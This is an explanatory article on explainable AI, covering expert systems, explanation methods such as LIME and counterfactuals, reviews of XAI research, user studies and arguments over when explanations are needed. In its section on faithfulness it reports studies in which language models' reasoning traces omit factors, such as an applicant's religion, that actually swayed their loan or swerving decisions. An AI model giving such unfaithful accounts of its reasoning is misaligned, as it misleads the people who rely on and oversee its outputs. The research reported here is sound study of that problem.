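# Where explanations matter in explainable AI: task settings and human reliance on outputs

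## Explanations of AI outputs and who uses them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An output is whatever the system gives its user, such as a prediction, label, recommendation, answer or finished piece of work. An explanation is information about an output or the model behind it that is meant to help a person understand why the system produced the output or judge whether it is right. These goals are separate, because a doctor may learn why a program suggested pneumonia and still not know whether the patient has it.

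Definitions of explainable AI differ in scope. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and adopted a narrow definition, research concerned with explaining an AI system's decision. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the wider definition used by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, under which the user should also learn where the system is strong or weak and how it will behave in future.

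### From expert systems to opaque models

The problem of explaining AI outputs is older than the term "explainable AI". In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One of them, MYCIN, identified the bacteria causing an infection. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by MYCIN's developers Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained itself to doctors. When MYCIN requested a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. In this example, the organism was already recorded as rod-shaped and gram-negative, so if the infection had begun outside hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) for one particular family of bacteria. The doctor could also type HOW beside any fact on the screen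 to see its origin, which was either another rule or the doctor's own earlier answer. Because people had written the rules, printing them in English was enough to give a readable account of the program's actual steps.

Readable rules were not enough to explain MYCIN's conclusions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA, cites a MYCIN rule under which an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. The rule does not include the reason living there matters, and the program held no such knowledge. The review also reports a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for medical diagnostic systems, in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. MYCIN's failure to catch on is weak evidence about explanations in particular, because clinics also had no computer terminals,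 someone had to enter all the data by hand, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

Schwalbe and Finzel trace the abbreviation "XAI" to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso's 2004 paper, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. Their system was part of a training game for US Army company commanders. After a mission, the player could click on a simulated soldier and pick questions about what its platoon was doing. The designers worried that players would otherwise blame the AI for failures caused by their own orders.

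Machine learning made outputs harder to explain because a learned model takes its form from data, not from rules that a specialist wrote and a system could print. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA started its programme because the newer techniques, especially deep neural networks, performed well but were opaque. Their graph shows the most accurate methods as the least explainable, but they call it "notional", and it sketches a supposed trade-off without using measurements. The programme began in May 2017 with 11 teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. From the start, it was aimed at users who depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's many alerts to examine further.

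### The kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank has trained a model on its past loans. The model uses an application to estimate the chance that the applicant will default, or fail to repay. For one applicant with an income of £30,000 a year, the estimate is 23 per cent, which is above the bank's cut-off of 20 per cent.

A local explanation covers a single output, such as that 23 per cent. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all applications, for example that existing debt generally counts for much more than length of employment. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, and also distinguish directly interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. A decision tree small enough for a loan officer to follow is directly interpretable, while a post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model is trained.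 Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, because explaining black boxes tends to perpetuate bad practice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), however, argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" itself needs testing. Researchers had made that claim about attention, the mechanism by which language models weight some words over others, until later experiments cast doubt on it.

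Explanations also come in different forms. For the loan applicant they might look like this:

- Feature importance shows how much each input counted towards the output: existing debt raised the estimate by nine points, and a clean payment record lowered it by four.
- A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If the model also took in a photograph of the house offered as security, the map might glow over a cracked wall.
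- An example-based explanation points to similar cases, here three earlier applicants with much the same income and debt whom the bank also refused.
- A counterfactual gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output: with an income of £45,000, the applicant would have got the loan.
- A written rationale puts reasons into prose: "Debt is high for this income, and the payment record only partly makes up for it."

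Some of these take real machinery to produce. A well-known method for feature importance is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. Applied to the loan, it makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's record, runs each through the model and collects the estimates. It then fits a much simpler formula to those estimates, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and counts a copy more heavily the closer it lies to the real record. Formally, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

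L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where *f* is the bank's model, π measures closeness to the applicant's record, L is the error *g* makes in imitating *f* near that record, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights in *g* are the explanation. LIME never looks inside *f*, so it works on any model, but the simplicity has a price. If the model's estimates bend sharply even among near-identical applicants, no short weighted sum will match them, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a faithful explanation of this form may then not exist.

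The counterfactual about the £45,000 income comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the output was *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have been *p′* if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. They add that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, because a person can alter only some variables, and that giving several different counterfactuals is often more helpful.

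### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

A bank could attach a fluent explanation to every loan refusal even if the explanation had nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

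An explanation can help people decide when to follow an output while telling them nothing true about how the model works. For example, a system could highlight random content words in a text whenever its output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would misdescribe the model every time. Experiments that score explanations by the quality of users' decisions therefore provide little evidence of whether those explanations are faithful to the model.

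Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not establish whether it is, because people who need the explanation do not know how the model works. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as erasing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. If removing the applicant's debt barely changes the model's output of 23 per cent, that is evidence against an explanation that ranks debt first. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some test of this kind, since an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something, and they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers have not settled how to measure that degree. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can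 vary across tasks and models.

It is easy to miss when a language model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer, because these models write well about anything, including their own answers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models approve or reject synthetic loan applications, in pairs that differed in a single attribute. They then read the reasoning traces, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion flipped the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. One trace described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the other described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither gave religion as a reason. The average effect was small, 3.7 percentage points more approvals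 for applicants from minority religions over 2,500 applications, but only 12.4 per cent of the responses in flipped cases cited religion. A loan officer would normally see only one of the two traces, and either would pass for sensible lending practice on its own.

Language models' explanations of their answers are informative on average, but that is little help to someone deciding a single case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a test in which other models had to predict what a language model would do on an altered version of a question. Seeing the model's explanation of its original answer improved the predictions in every case, and for the best models it corrected about a third of the wrong ones. The paper also reports misleading explanations. On a question about whether to swerve for pedestrians, swapping the pedestrians' genders led one model to swerve, contrary to its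 explanation, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on that question.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also give a wrong prediction with a faithful explanation, one that accurately reflects how the model reached it. If the loan model overrates the risk because it puts too much weight on a recent change of address, a faithful explanation will show that, and a loan officer who notices can discount the estimate.

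### Four people and one estimate

The 23 per cent can enter the bank's business in several ways, and the person who needs an explanation changes with each.

The model's estimate may trigger an automatic refusal. No employee then looks at the file, so the person at the bank who has relied on the model is the executive who approved the cut-off. The executive's question is whether the model as a whole generally bases its estimates on defensible factors. To answer it, Arya and colleagues suggest a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one and is readable by a person.

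The estimate may instead advise a loan officer who makes the final decision. The officer must judge whether 23 per cent is right for this applicant, and may have information that was not in the model's input, such as that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. Arya and colleagues propose showing the officer similar applicants who received the same decision.

A developer who inspects an explanation wants to know whether the model has learned something it should not have. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly classified 94 per cent of the held-out test posts. LIME revealed a flaw that was not visible in the accuracy figure. The model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those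 were in the atheism class.

Finally, the applicant may contest the refusal. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation can help someone in that position understand the decision, give them grounds to challenge it, and show what would have to change for a better result. The income counterfactual can do all three. If the applicant actually earns £46,000, the bank has the wrong figure on file and the applicant has grounds to complain. If £30,000 is correct, the applicant at least knows how much more they would need to earn.

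An explanation that suits one user can be nearly useless to another. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a study of explanations for loan denials, considers the explanation that a bank refused person A because A's profile resembled that of person B, whom it also refused. An AI scientist can use this to validate the model, but the applicant can do very little with it. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a later account of the software toolkit that Arya and colleagues released, matches different methods to data scientists, loan officers and bank customers. All these pairings are designers' judgements about what people in each role need, and experiments are needed to test whether the explanations improve anyone's decisions.

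### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on an AI output. For example, a loan officer relies on a model's estimate if she refuses an application because of it, regardless of what she thinks of the model.

Trust is an attitude, and people can rely on a model without trusting it or trust it without relying on it. An officer who distrusts the model may still follow it when he has forty files to clear by five o'clock, while a colleague who speaks warmly of it may overrule it on the one file where she knows the employer. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of decisions. The literature does not always separate trust from reliance. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, define trusting a prediction as trusting it enough to take some action based on it, which combines the attitude and the act. They do distinguish this from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it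 is in use.

In the loan example, only the executive and the loan officer rely on the estimate. The developer examines it. The applicant, who perhaps has the strongest claim to an explanation, does not act on the estimate but is affected when someone else relies on it.

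## Which tasks explainable AI research studies

The loan officer in the bank example works in a decision-support setting, where the AI advises and a person makes the final decision. Researchers have tried out explanations most often in this setting, according to *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Islam and colleagues, 2022). The review sorted 137 articles, most of them from 2018 to 2020, by domain, such as healthcare or finance, and by task. Adding up the task counts across all domains gives 36 articles on decision support, 27 on image processing, 24 on general supervised tasks and 15 on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or other items to a user. In a supervised task, a model learns from examples that come with the right answer, as the bank's model learned from past loans whose outcome the bank knew.

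| Task | All articles | Healthcare | No particular domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 36 | 20 | 13 | 3 |
| Image processing | 27 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| General supervised tasks | 24 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Recommender systems | 15 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Everything else | 35 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 137 | 30 | 65 | 42 |

Healthcare is the largest domain, with 30 articles. Industry comes next with 10, half of them on predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will need repair). Nearly half of the articles don't belong to a specific domain. The rest are spread thinly across many domains, from facial recognition to the modelling of gene relationships.

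### Reading the counts

Islam and colleagues conclude that researchers use explainable AI most "where humans are directly involved". The decision-support articles support this, since a doctor or a judge has to act on the output. The rest of the table supports it much less. For example, 20 articles are about classifying images in general, with no domain and no particular person who would use the output. The conclusion is also hard to prove wrong, because almost every AI system involves a person somewhere, such as an engineer who reads a maintenance forecast or a viewer who picks a film.

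A proper test would require knowing how much AI research is done in each domain. Healthcare accounts for 22 per cent of the articles in the review. If it also accounted for 22 per cent of all AI research, we would expect that share even if researchers added explanations without considering who was involved.

Even a better count would show where researchers work, not where people need explanations. The review includes three articles on the judicial system and three on entertainment, but that doesn't mean a judge deciding whether to release a defendant needs an explanation only as much as someone choosing a film. Islam and colleagues treat the small numbers of articles on courts, finance and education as a gap that researchers should fill.

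Some fields may also have met the need for explanations in ways that counts of explainable AI research miss. Saarela and Podgorelec (2024), in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that countless papers use decision trees and logistic regression, which people can read directly, without listing them as explainable AI methods. In their sample, finance accounted for 1 per cent of the applications of neural networks but 9 per cent of those of linear or logistic regression. A bank that scores loans with a short, readable formula can explain every refusal, yet it may never appear in a review of explainable AI.

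The categories are of different kinds. "Image processing" refers to an input, "decision support" to a use, "supervised" to a way of training, and "recommender system" to a type of product. A program that marks a suspected tumour on a scan for a radiologist fits both image processing and decision support. Islam and colleagues put only three healthcare articles under image processing and 20 under decision support, but at least two of those 20 used Grad-CAM, a technique that draws saliency maps and that researchers mostly apply to images. The image processing total of 27 therefore probably understates the work on images, and the order of the top two categories could easily have been reversed.

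### Counts since 2021

Saarela and Podgorelec reviewed 512 journal articles published between January 2021 and February 2024. They report that most came from health, where cancer, COVID-19 and medical imaging were prominent topics. In 70 per cent of cases the model was used for classification, where the output is a label such as "malignant". The articles still covered a wide range of applications, including work on bark beetle infestations in forests, cracks in concrete and sarcasm in dialogue.

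Much of the apparent growth in healthcare's share, from 22 per cent to more than half, comes from what the reviewers chose to count. Saarela and Podgorelec searched for articles about applications and excluded those that only presented general methods. Similarly removing the 65 articles without a domain from the older review leaves healthcare with 30 out of 72, or 42 per cent.

The newest and largest count is a by-product of research on something else. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, were testing a method for mapping research fields and took explainable AI as one of their trial cases. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for English-language journal articles with "explainable AI" or a variant in the title. The search returned 3,629, published from 2017 to 2025. They then grouped 3,488 of them by shared keywords into 29 themes. The largest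 theme, with 390 articles, has little to do with any particular task: its characteristic keywords are "random forest", a type of model, and a standard way of measuring accuracy. Among the themes that do point to a task or a kind of data are:

- cybersecurity, chiefly detecting intrusions into networks (305 articles)
- language processing and large language models (218)
- magnetic resonance imaging and brain tumours (190)
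- remote sensing and spatial analysis (183)
- predictive maintenance (140)
- education and student data (116)
- decision support, mixed up with road transport (58)

The clearest change is in language tasks. Islam and colleagues listed only one article under natural language processing. Recommendation is not a characteristic keyword of any theme, though some themes may well include articles on it.

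The apparent fall of decision support from first place to a minor topic is an effect of the method, which assigns each article to exactly one theme. A paper on diagnosing brain tumours is grouped with brain scans even if its system advises a surgeon. The grouping is also unstable, so the individual totals are rough. When Aria and colleagues repeated it, the average agreement between runs was 0.45, where 1 means identical themes and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

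Their analysis of citations is more informative about why researchers study the tasks they do. Articles that build on Grad-CAM and the image-recognition networks it explains include work on both brain tumours and plant diseases. Articles that build on tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, include work on remote sensing and financial fraud detection. Aria and colleagues conclude that explanation methods spread from a few technical bases into many fields of application, while the conceptual literature on explainability mostly stays within its own topics. On this account, researchers' choice of tasks depends a good deal on which methods are available. Once a method exists for explaining image classifiers, anyone with labelled leaf photographs can write a paper applying it, without first asking whether farmers want to see a saliency map.

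### How many papers test explanations on people

These counts include papers whether or not anybody looked at the explanations. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, measured how often researchers check their claims with people. They spent three months refining a search of Scopus, including preprints, with a professional librarian. The search found 18,254 papers from the past decade with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253 papers and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method with people and 109 had not. The headline figure of 0.7 per cent is 128 divided by 18,254.

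Some of the 109 papers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Others compared the system's output with labels people had supplied earlier, which used human data but didn't have anyone read an explanation.

The 0.7 per cent is best read as a minimum, because Suh and colleagues scored only the 253 papers and counted the other 18,001 as untested. The 253 papers all had a word such as "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 nurses" would have been missed unless it also used one of the listed phrases. The 18,254 also include papers that did not need such a test, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which specialists can check directly. Suh and colleagues think these papers are a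 small minority.

Suh and colleagues add that even if their search had missed nine out of ten papers that tested explanations with people, the true figure would be only 7 per cent. Other reviews suggest that they could well have missed that many. Saarela and Podgorelec found that about 8 per cent of their 512 articles asked domain experts to evaluate the explanations, and that more than 58 per cent did not evaluate them at all. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five evaluated with users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers in healthcare alone, nearly two thirds as many as Suh and colleagues found across all domains. The proportion depends on which papers are counted, but the highest of these figures is still only one in five.

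The tests that papers do run are not always informative. Of the 128 papers that ran one, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to judge tools intended for doctors, pilots or security specialists, and several relied on two or three experts. Some only asked, "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others compared the new explanation with one that had obvious faults, such as grammatical errors, so almost any method would have looked better.

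### Who takes part, and in what task

Reviews limited to user studies find related problems. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 such studies, of which 81 had fewer than 100 participants. Only 57 reported what the participants knew about the subject matter, and only 34 reported what they knew about AI. As a result, readers of over half of the studies cannot tell whether the participants resembled the people who would use the system.

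In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) investigated why explainable AI studies often contradict one another. They examined 37 studies in which people used AI to help them analyse data and reach a conclusion, as a teacher might when identifying students who need extra attention. They suspected that the studies had used the same name for very different tasks, and proposed that researchers record who is analysing, what they are analysing, and why.

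"Who" covers people's knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI. A doctor, for example, may know the domain well but know nothing about AI.

"Why" covers the kind of conclusion a person wants to reach. A diagnostic task asks about the present and has an answer someone can check, such as whether a patient has cancer. A prognostic task asks about the future with incomplete information, such as whether the patient will recover within a year. Ziadeh and Knoche add inferential tasks to these familiar types. In an inferential task, someone must explain what has already happened without all the relevant data, such as why a hospital's results got worse. They also distinguish people who come to the data with a hypothesis from people who do not. Most of the studies showed participants the AI's recommendation before they could form their own view, whereas specialists usually look at the raw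 data first and then want the AI to confirm or change their opinion.

"What" covers the data, including the number of variables and how clear-cut the cases are. People can easily decide on a student with outstanding marks and may not bother to read an explanation, but a student with a mixed record is harder to judge. Ziadeh and Knoche found only one study that reported how complex its task was, and only one that reported how clear-cut its cases were. Without this information, it is difficult to tell whether opposite results in two studies reflect different effects of explanations or only differences in task difficulty.

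The studies also seldom involve target users, the people a system is supposed to help. Ziadeh and Knoche found that only 12 of 41 had tested the system with the domain experts it was meant for. (The total is higher than 37, apparently because some studies that set two tasks count twice.) The rest used data analysts or crowd workers, who are paid to do small online jobs.

The choice of participants and task may affect whether a study finds automation bias, a tendency to go along with the AI's recommendation even against one's own judgement. Ziadeh and Knoche list nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four that did not find it gave domain experts a task from their own work. Five of those that did had recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did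 a realistic task and still showed the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche explain this by saying that people who gain nothing by checking the AI do not check it. That is plausible, and it would mean that experiments with crowd workers exaggerate the problem for professionals. But the explanation rests on a handful of studies that differed in many other ways, including how often they asked people to predict the future, and the breakdown adds up to ten studies where the text says nine. Researchers would need to give experts and crowd workers the same task to settle the question.

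The shortage is less severe in healthcare, where 75 of the 82 papers in the review mainly involved people with medical knowledge. The studies averaged only 34.5 such participants, roughly what one would expect given how busy clinicians are.

### Six reasons for wanting an explanation

One way out of the muddle of inputs, uses and products is to sort the research by what people want an explanation for. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, do this. A usage context, in their sense, is a situation in which someone seeks explanations for a particular purpose, and the same context can occur in many applications. They drew up six, mainly from an earlier study of 16 real AI systems. In terms of the bank's loan model, they might look like this:

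- Model improvement: a developer hunts for the cause of bad estimates in order to fix it.
- Capability assessment: a loan officer who has just started using the model finds out what it does well and badly.
- Decision support: the officer decides on an application with the estimate on the screen.
- Adapting control: a user learns how the system treats their data so that they can adjust it.
- Domain learning: a trainee studies the model to learn what tends to lead to default.
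- Model auditing: a compliance officer checks that the model obeys the law.

Liao and colleagues deliberately left out contesting a model's decision, as a refused applicant might, reasoning that this happens after a person's immediate interaction with the system.

They then asked people what makes an explanation good in each context. The first survey went to 35 experts on explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers. Each expert considered one of five applications: personal investment, loan applications, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk that an offender will reoffend. For each usage context, the experts rated the importance of 12 criteria on a scale from 1 to 5. The two experts with no experience of developing models did not answer for model improvement.

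The criteria include faithfulness, uncertainty, translucence, completeness, actionability and interactivity. Uncertainty means the explanation reflects how confident the AI is in its output. A translucent explanation states its limits, such as the conditions under which it holds. A complete one covers everything the AI uses, or applies to many other outputs. An actionable explanation helps the user work out what to do next, and an interactive one lets the user ask follow-up questions and get answers.

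The experts rated the criteria differently depending on the usage context. The difference was starkest for completeness, which they ranked third out of 12 for auditing and last for decision support.

| Criterion | Decision support | Auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Uncertainty | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Faithfulness | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Translucence | 4.11 | 4.43 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.97 | 3.49 |
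| Actionability | 3.91 | 3.06 |
| Completeness | 3.11 | 4.37 |

The difference makes sense because an auditor who overlooks one factor may miss the one that is illegal to use, while an officer deciding a single application mostly needs to know whether to believe the model's estimate. One of the experts said that users who know how certain the model is can tell when to be extra careful.

Liao and colleagues detected no difference between applications in how experts rated the criteria, for example between experts who had loans in mind and those who had medical diagnosis in mind. This gives limited support for sorting research by purpose. The 35 experts were spread over five applications, about seven to each, so the survey could reveal only a large difference. Liao and colleagues also chose all five applications because they involve high-stakes decisions, so the survey does not show whether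 someone choosing a film wants the same things as someone choosing a treatment.

The second survey covered 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets and was limited to an investment application. Participants first had to pass a short training exercise on what the criteria meant. For auditing, they rated faithfulness highest, as the experts did, but gave it a higher score of 4.78. For decision support, their top criteria were uncertainty and translucence, both at 4.38, followed by faithfulness at 4.31. They rated interactivity lower than the experts did, at 3.81. Liao and colleagues suggest that users might prefer a system that offers the right explanation unprompted to one they have to question.

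Liao and colleagues propose that developers could score a technique on every criterion, multiply each score by a weight for the intended context, and add up the results, using the ratings as a guide to the weights. They expect an explanation by examples to score well for decision support and badly for auditing, but the raw ratings are too close together to produce that difference. Suppose such an explanation scores 5 for uncertainty and comprehensibility, 2 for stability and completeness, and 3 for everything else. Weighted by the two surveys' combined ratings, it averages 3.21 for decision support and 3.16 for auditing. To separate the two contexts, developers would have to increase the differences between the weights, and the surveys don't establish by how much.

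All of these ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and Liao and colleagues warn that they may not match how people behave. For decision support, the crowd workers rated compactness lowest of the 12 criteria, at 2.84. They had read only a definition of it, and might feel differently if they had to read a long explanation while working.

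## Why relying on an output creates a need for explanation

The ratings that Liao and colleagues collected show what people think they would want from an explanation, but not whether they need one. The usual argument for a need starts from someone who is about to act on an output. It has five premises:

1. The output is sometimes wrong.
2. The user answers for the result.
3. The user must therefore tell good outputs from bad ones case by case.
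4. Accuracy figures alone do not allow the user to do this.
5. An explanation can.

The conclusion is that people who rely on an output need an explanation of it.

The argument has a gap even if every premise is true. The premises show that an explanation would work, but people only *need* one if nothing else would work as well. The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. On this view, people who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem have picked one solution in advance. So at each step it is worth asking whether something other than an explanation would work.

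### Premise 1: the output is sometimes wrong

Some systems' mistakes are so rare or harmless that users hardly need to think about them. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) see no need for explanation if bad results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so well that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, aircraft collision avoidance and postal code sorting, where the post office can forward a letter that was sent to the wrong town because of a misread code.

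In other cases, they trace the need for explanation to an "incompleteness in the problem formalization". The designers could not write down everything they wanted from the system, so it can score well on every test and still do the wrong thing. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. When several sensors track a missile, for example, engineers can calculate how far off the combined estimate of its position may be. The bank's estimate of 23 per cent involves uncertainty too. If the model is right on average, about 77 of every 100 applicants with that estimate would repay, and an explanation won't identify which 77. But the bank may also have wanted to lend fairly, or to consider a job that starts next month, and yet have trained the model only to predict default from past records. The problem given to the model would then be incomplete, and a margin of error would not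 reveal what was left out.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which incompleteness arises. A scientist's goal is knowledge, which nobody can fully specify. A car's designers cannot list every scenario in which it might fail. A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or may leave out a bias that nobody thought of. A clinical system may be designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict, and people have to settle the conflict case by case.

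A low error rate on a test therefore doesn't prove that outputs are rarely wrong by the standard that matters. But incomplete specification cannot be enough on its own to create a need for explanation, because hardly any problem is completely specified. For example, nobody has written down everything a postal service wants from its sorting machines. Those machines don't need to explain their outputs because their mistakes do little harm and they have a long record of use.

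### Premise 2: the user answers for the result

Doctors are responsible for choosing drugs that trials have shown to work, but they don't have to know how those drugs work. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared AI with medicine in this way in a 2019 essay. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. London would limit AI systems to the specific tasks on which their accuracy has been tested. By this reasoning, a loan officer who uses a model for the task on which it was properly tested has acted responsibly, even if the model is wrong about one applicant.

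Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that accountability also involves finding out why a mistake happened, so that it doesn't happen again. An officer who followed an opaque model can only point to the model, and the inquiry may end there. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible in such cases. Buijsman makes the narrower claim that someone has to account for the mistake and that opacity makes this much harder.

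The user's responsibility depends on the job. If the bank employs the officer to catch the model's mistakes, she is responsible for individual cases and needs a way to find those mistakes. If the bank only wants her signature on every refusal, an explanation will do little good because she has no real power to act on it, and the responsibility belongs with whoever chose the model.

### Premise 3: the user must judge case by case

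A person who is less accurate than the system may do best to follow it every time. London's main worry is that doctors will insist on explainable systems and get less accurate ones, leaving some patients undiagnosed and others with needless tests. He adds that medicine has a bad record with persuasive explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, and it took a series of clinical trials to show it was false.

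Durán and Jongsma (2021) call their similar view computational reliabilism. They say a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from an AI system because the system is reliable, even if no one can explain the dose. But they require more than a good test score. As Buijsman reads them, a system that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it tested well, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) is the latest statement of the position.

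Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, an accurate model does not guarantee good ones. In high-stakes work, a person usually decides what to do with the model's output. Buijsman cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. The group with the more accurate system also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking the system's output.

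The study is good evidence that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. It is weaker evidence that explanations are needed, because it compared levels of accuracy, not systems with and without explanations. An employer could equally conclude that it should drop the recruiters and let the system decide. Buijsman answers that high-stakes systems rarely act without human oversight, which the law often requires, and that organisations also need explanations to correct mistakes later. He also concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results despite these difficulties, outcomes provide no argument against using it.

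London and Buijsman therefore disagree less than they seem to. London wants trials that compare a system with standard care and measure what happens to patients, not just how often the system is right. If the doctors in such a trial used the system as they would at work, the results would reflect any carelessness of the kind Buijsman worries about. They disagree mainly about what such trials would find.

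A better reason to judge case by case is that the user may have information the model lacks. A loan officer who has heard about an applicant's new job can improve on the model's output for that applicant, even if she is less accurate than the model on average. If she always follows the model, she makes no use of what she knows. But users who have no extra information and are less accurate than the system have no good reason to judge case by case.

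### Premise 4: accuracy figures are not enough

Suppose the bank also has a tool that labels payslips "genuine" or "forged", and that either label is right 90 per cent of the time. An officer who sees the label "genuine" should reject it and check the payslip herself when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *R*,

where *p* is the chance that the label is wrong, *F* is the cost of following a wrong label and *R* is the cost of rejecting a right one. If the two costs are equal, she should reject the label when *p* is more than one half. The accuracy figure puts *p* at 10 per cent for every payslip, so she never rejects it. If accepting a forgery costs 20 times as much as a needless check, she should reject the label whenever *p* is above about 5 per cent, which means every time. The figure can justify a rule for the whole pile, but it cannot help her tell one payslip from another.

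More detailed figures can help the officer decide which labels to check. The tool could come with a separate accuracy figure for each type of payslip, or a confidence score for each label. If 99 per cent of the labels with a score of 0.99 are right, the officer can let those through and examine the rest, without knowing how the tool works. Krishnan makes a related point about discrimination. According to Buijsman, she holds that the distribution of a model's outcomes is enough to identify a bias, and that developers can correct it without being able to interpret the model.

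Accuracy statistics can miss a model's flaw when the test data have the same gap as the training data. In a well-known case, a model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they had asthma. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A separate accuracy figure for asthmatics would have looked fine, but using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Anyone who could see that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk had reason to investigate.

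London draws a different lesson from the same case. The model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a question on which nobody had tested it. London is right, but someone first has to notice that the two questions differ, and examining what the model has learned is one way to do that. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises or to help doctors and machines decide well together, and accuracy on old records does not establish either.

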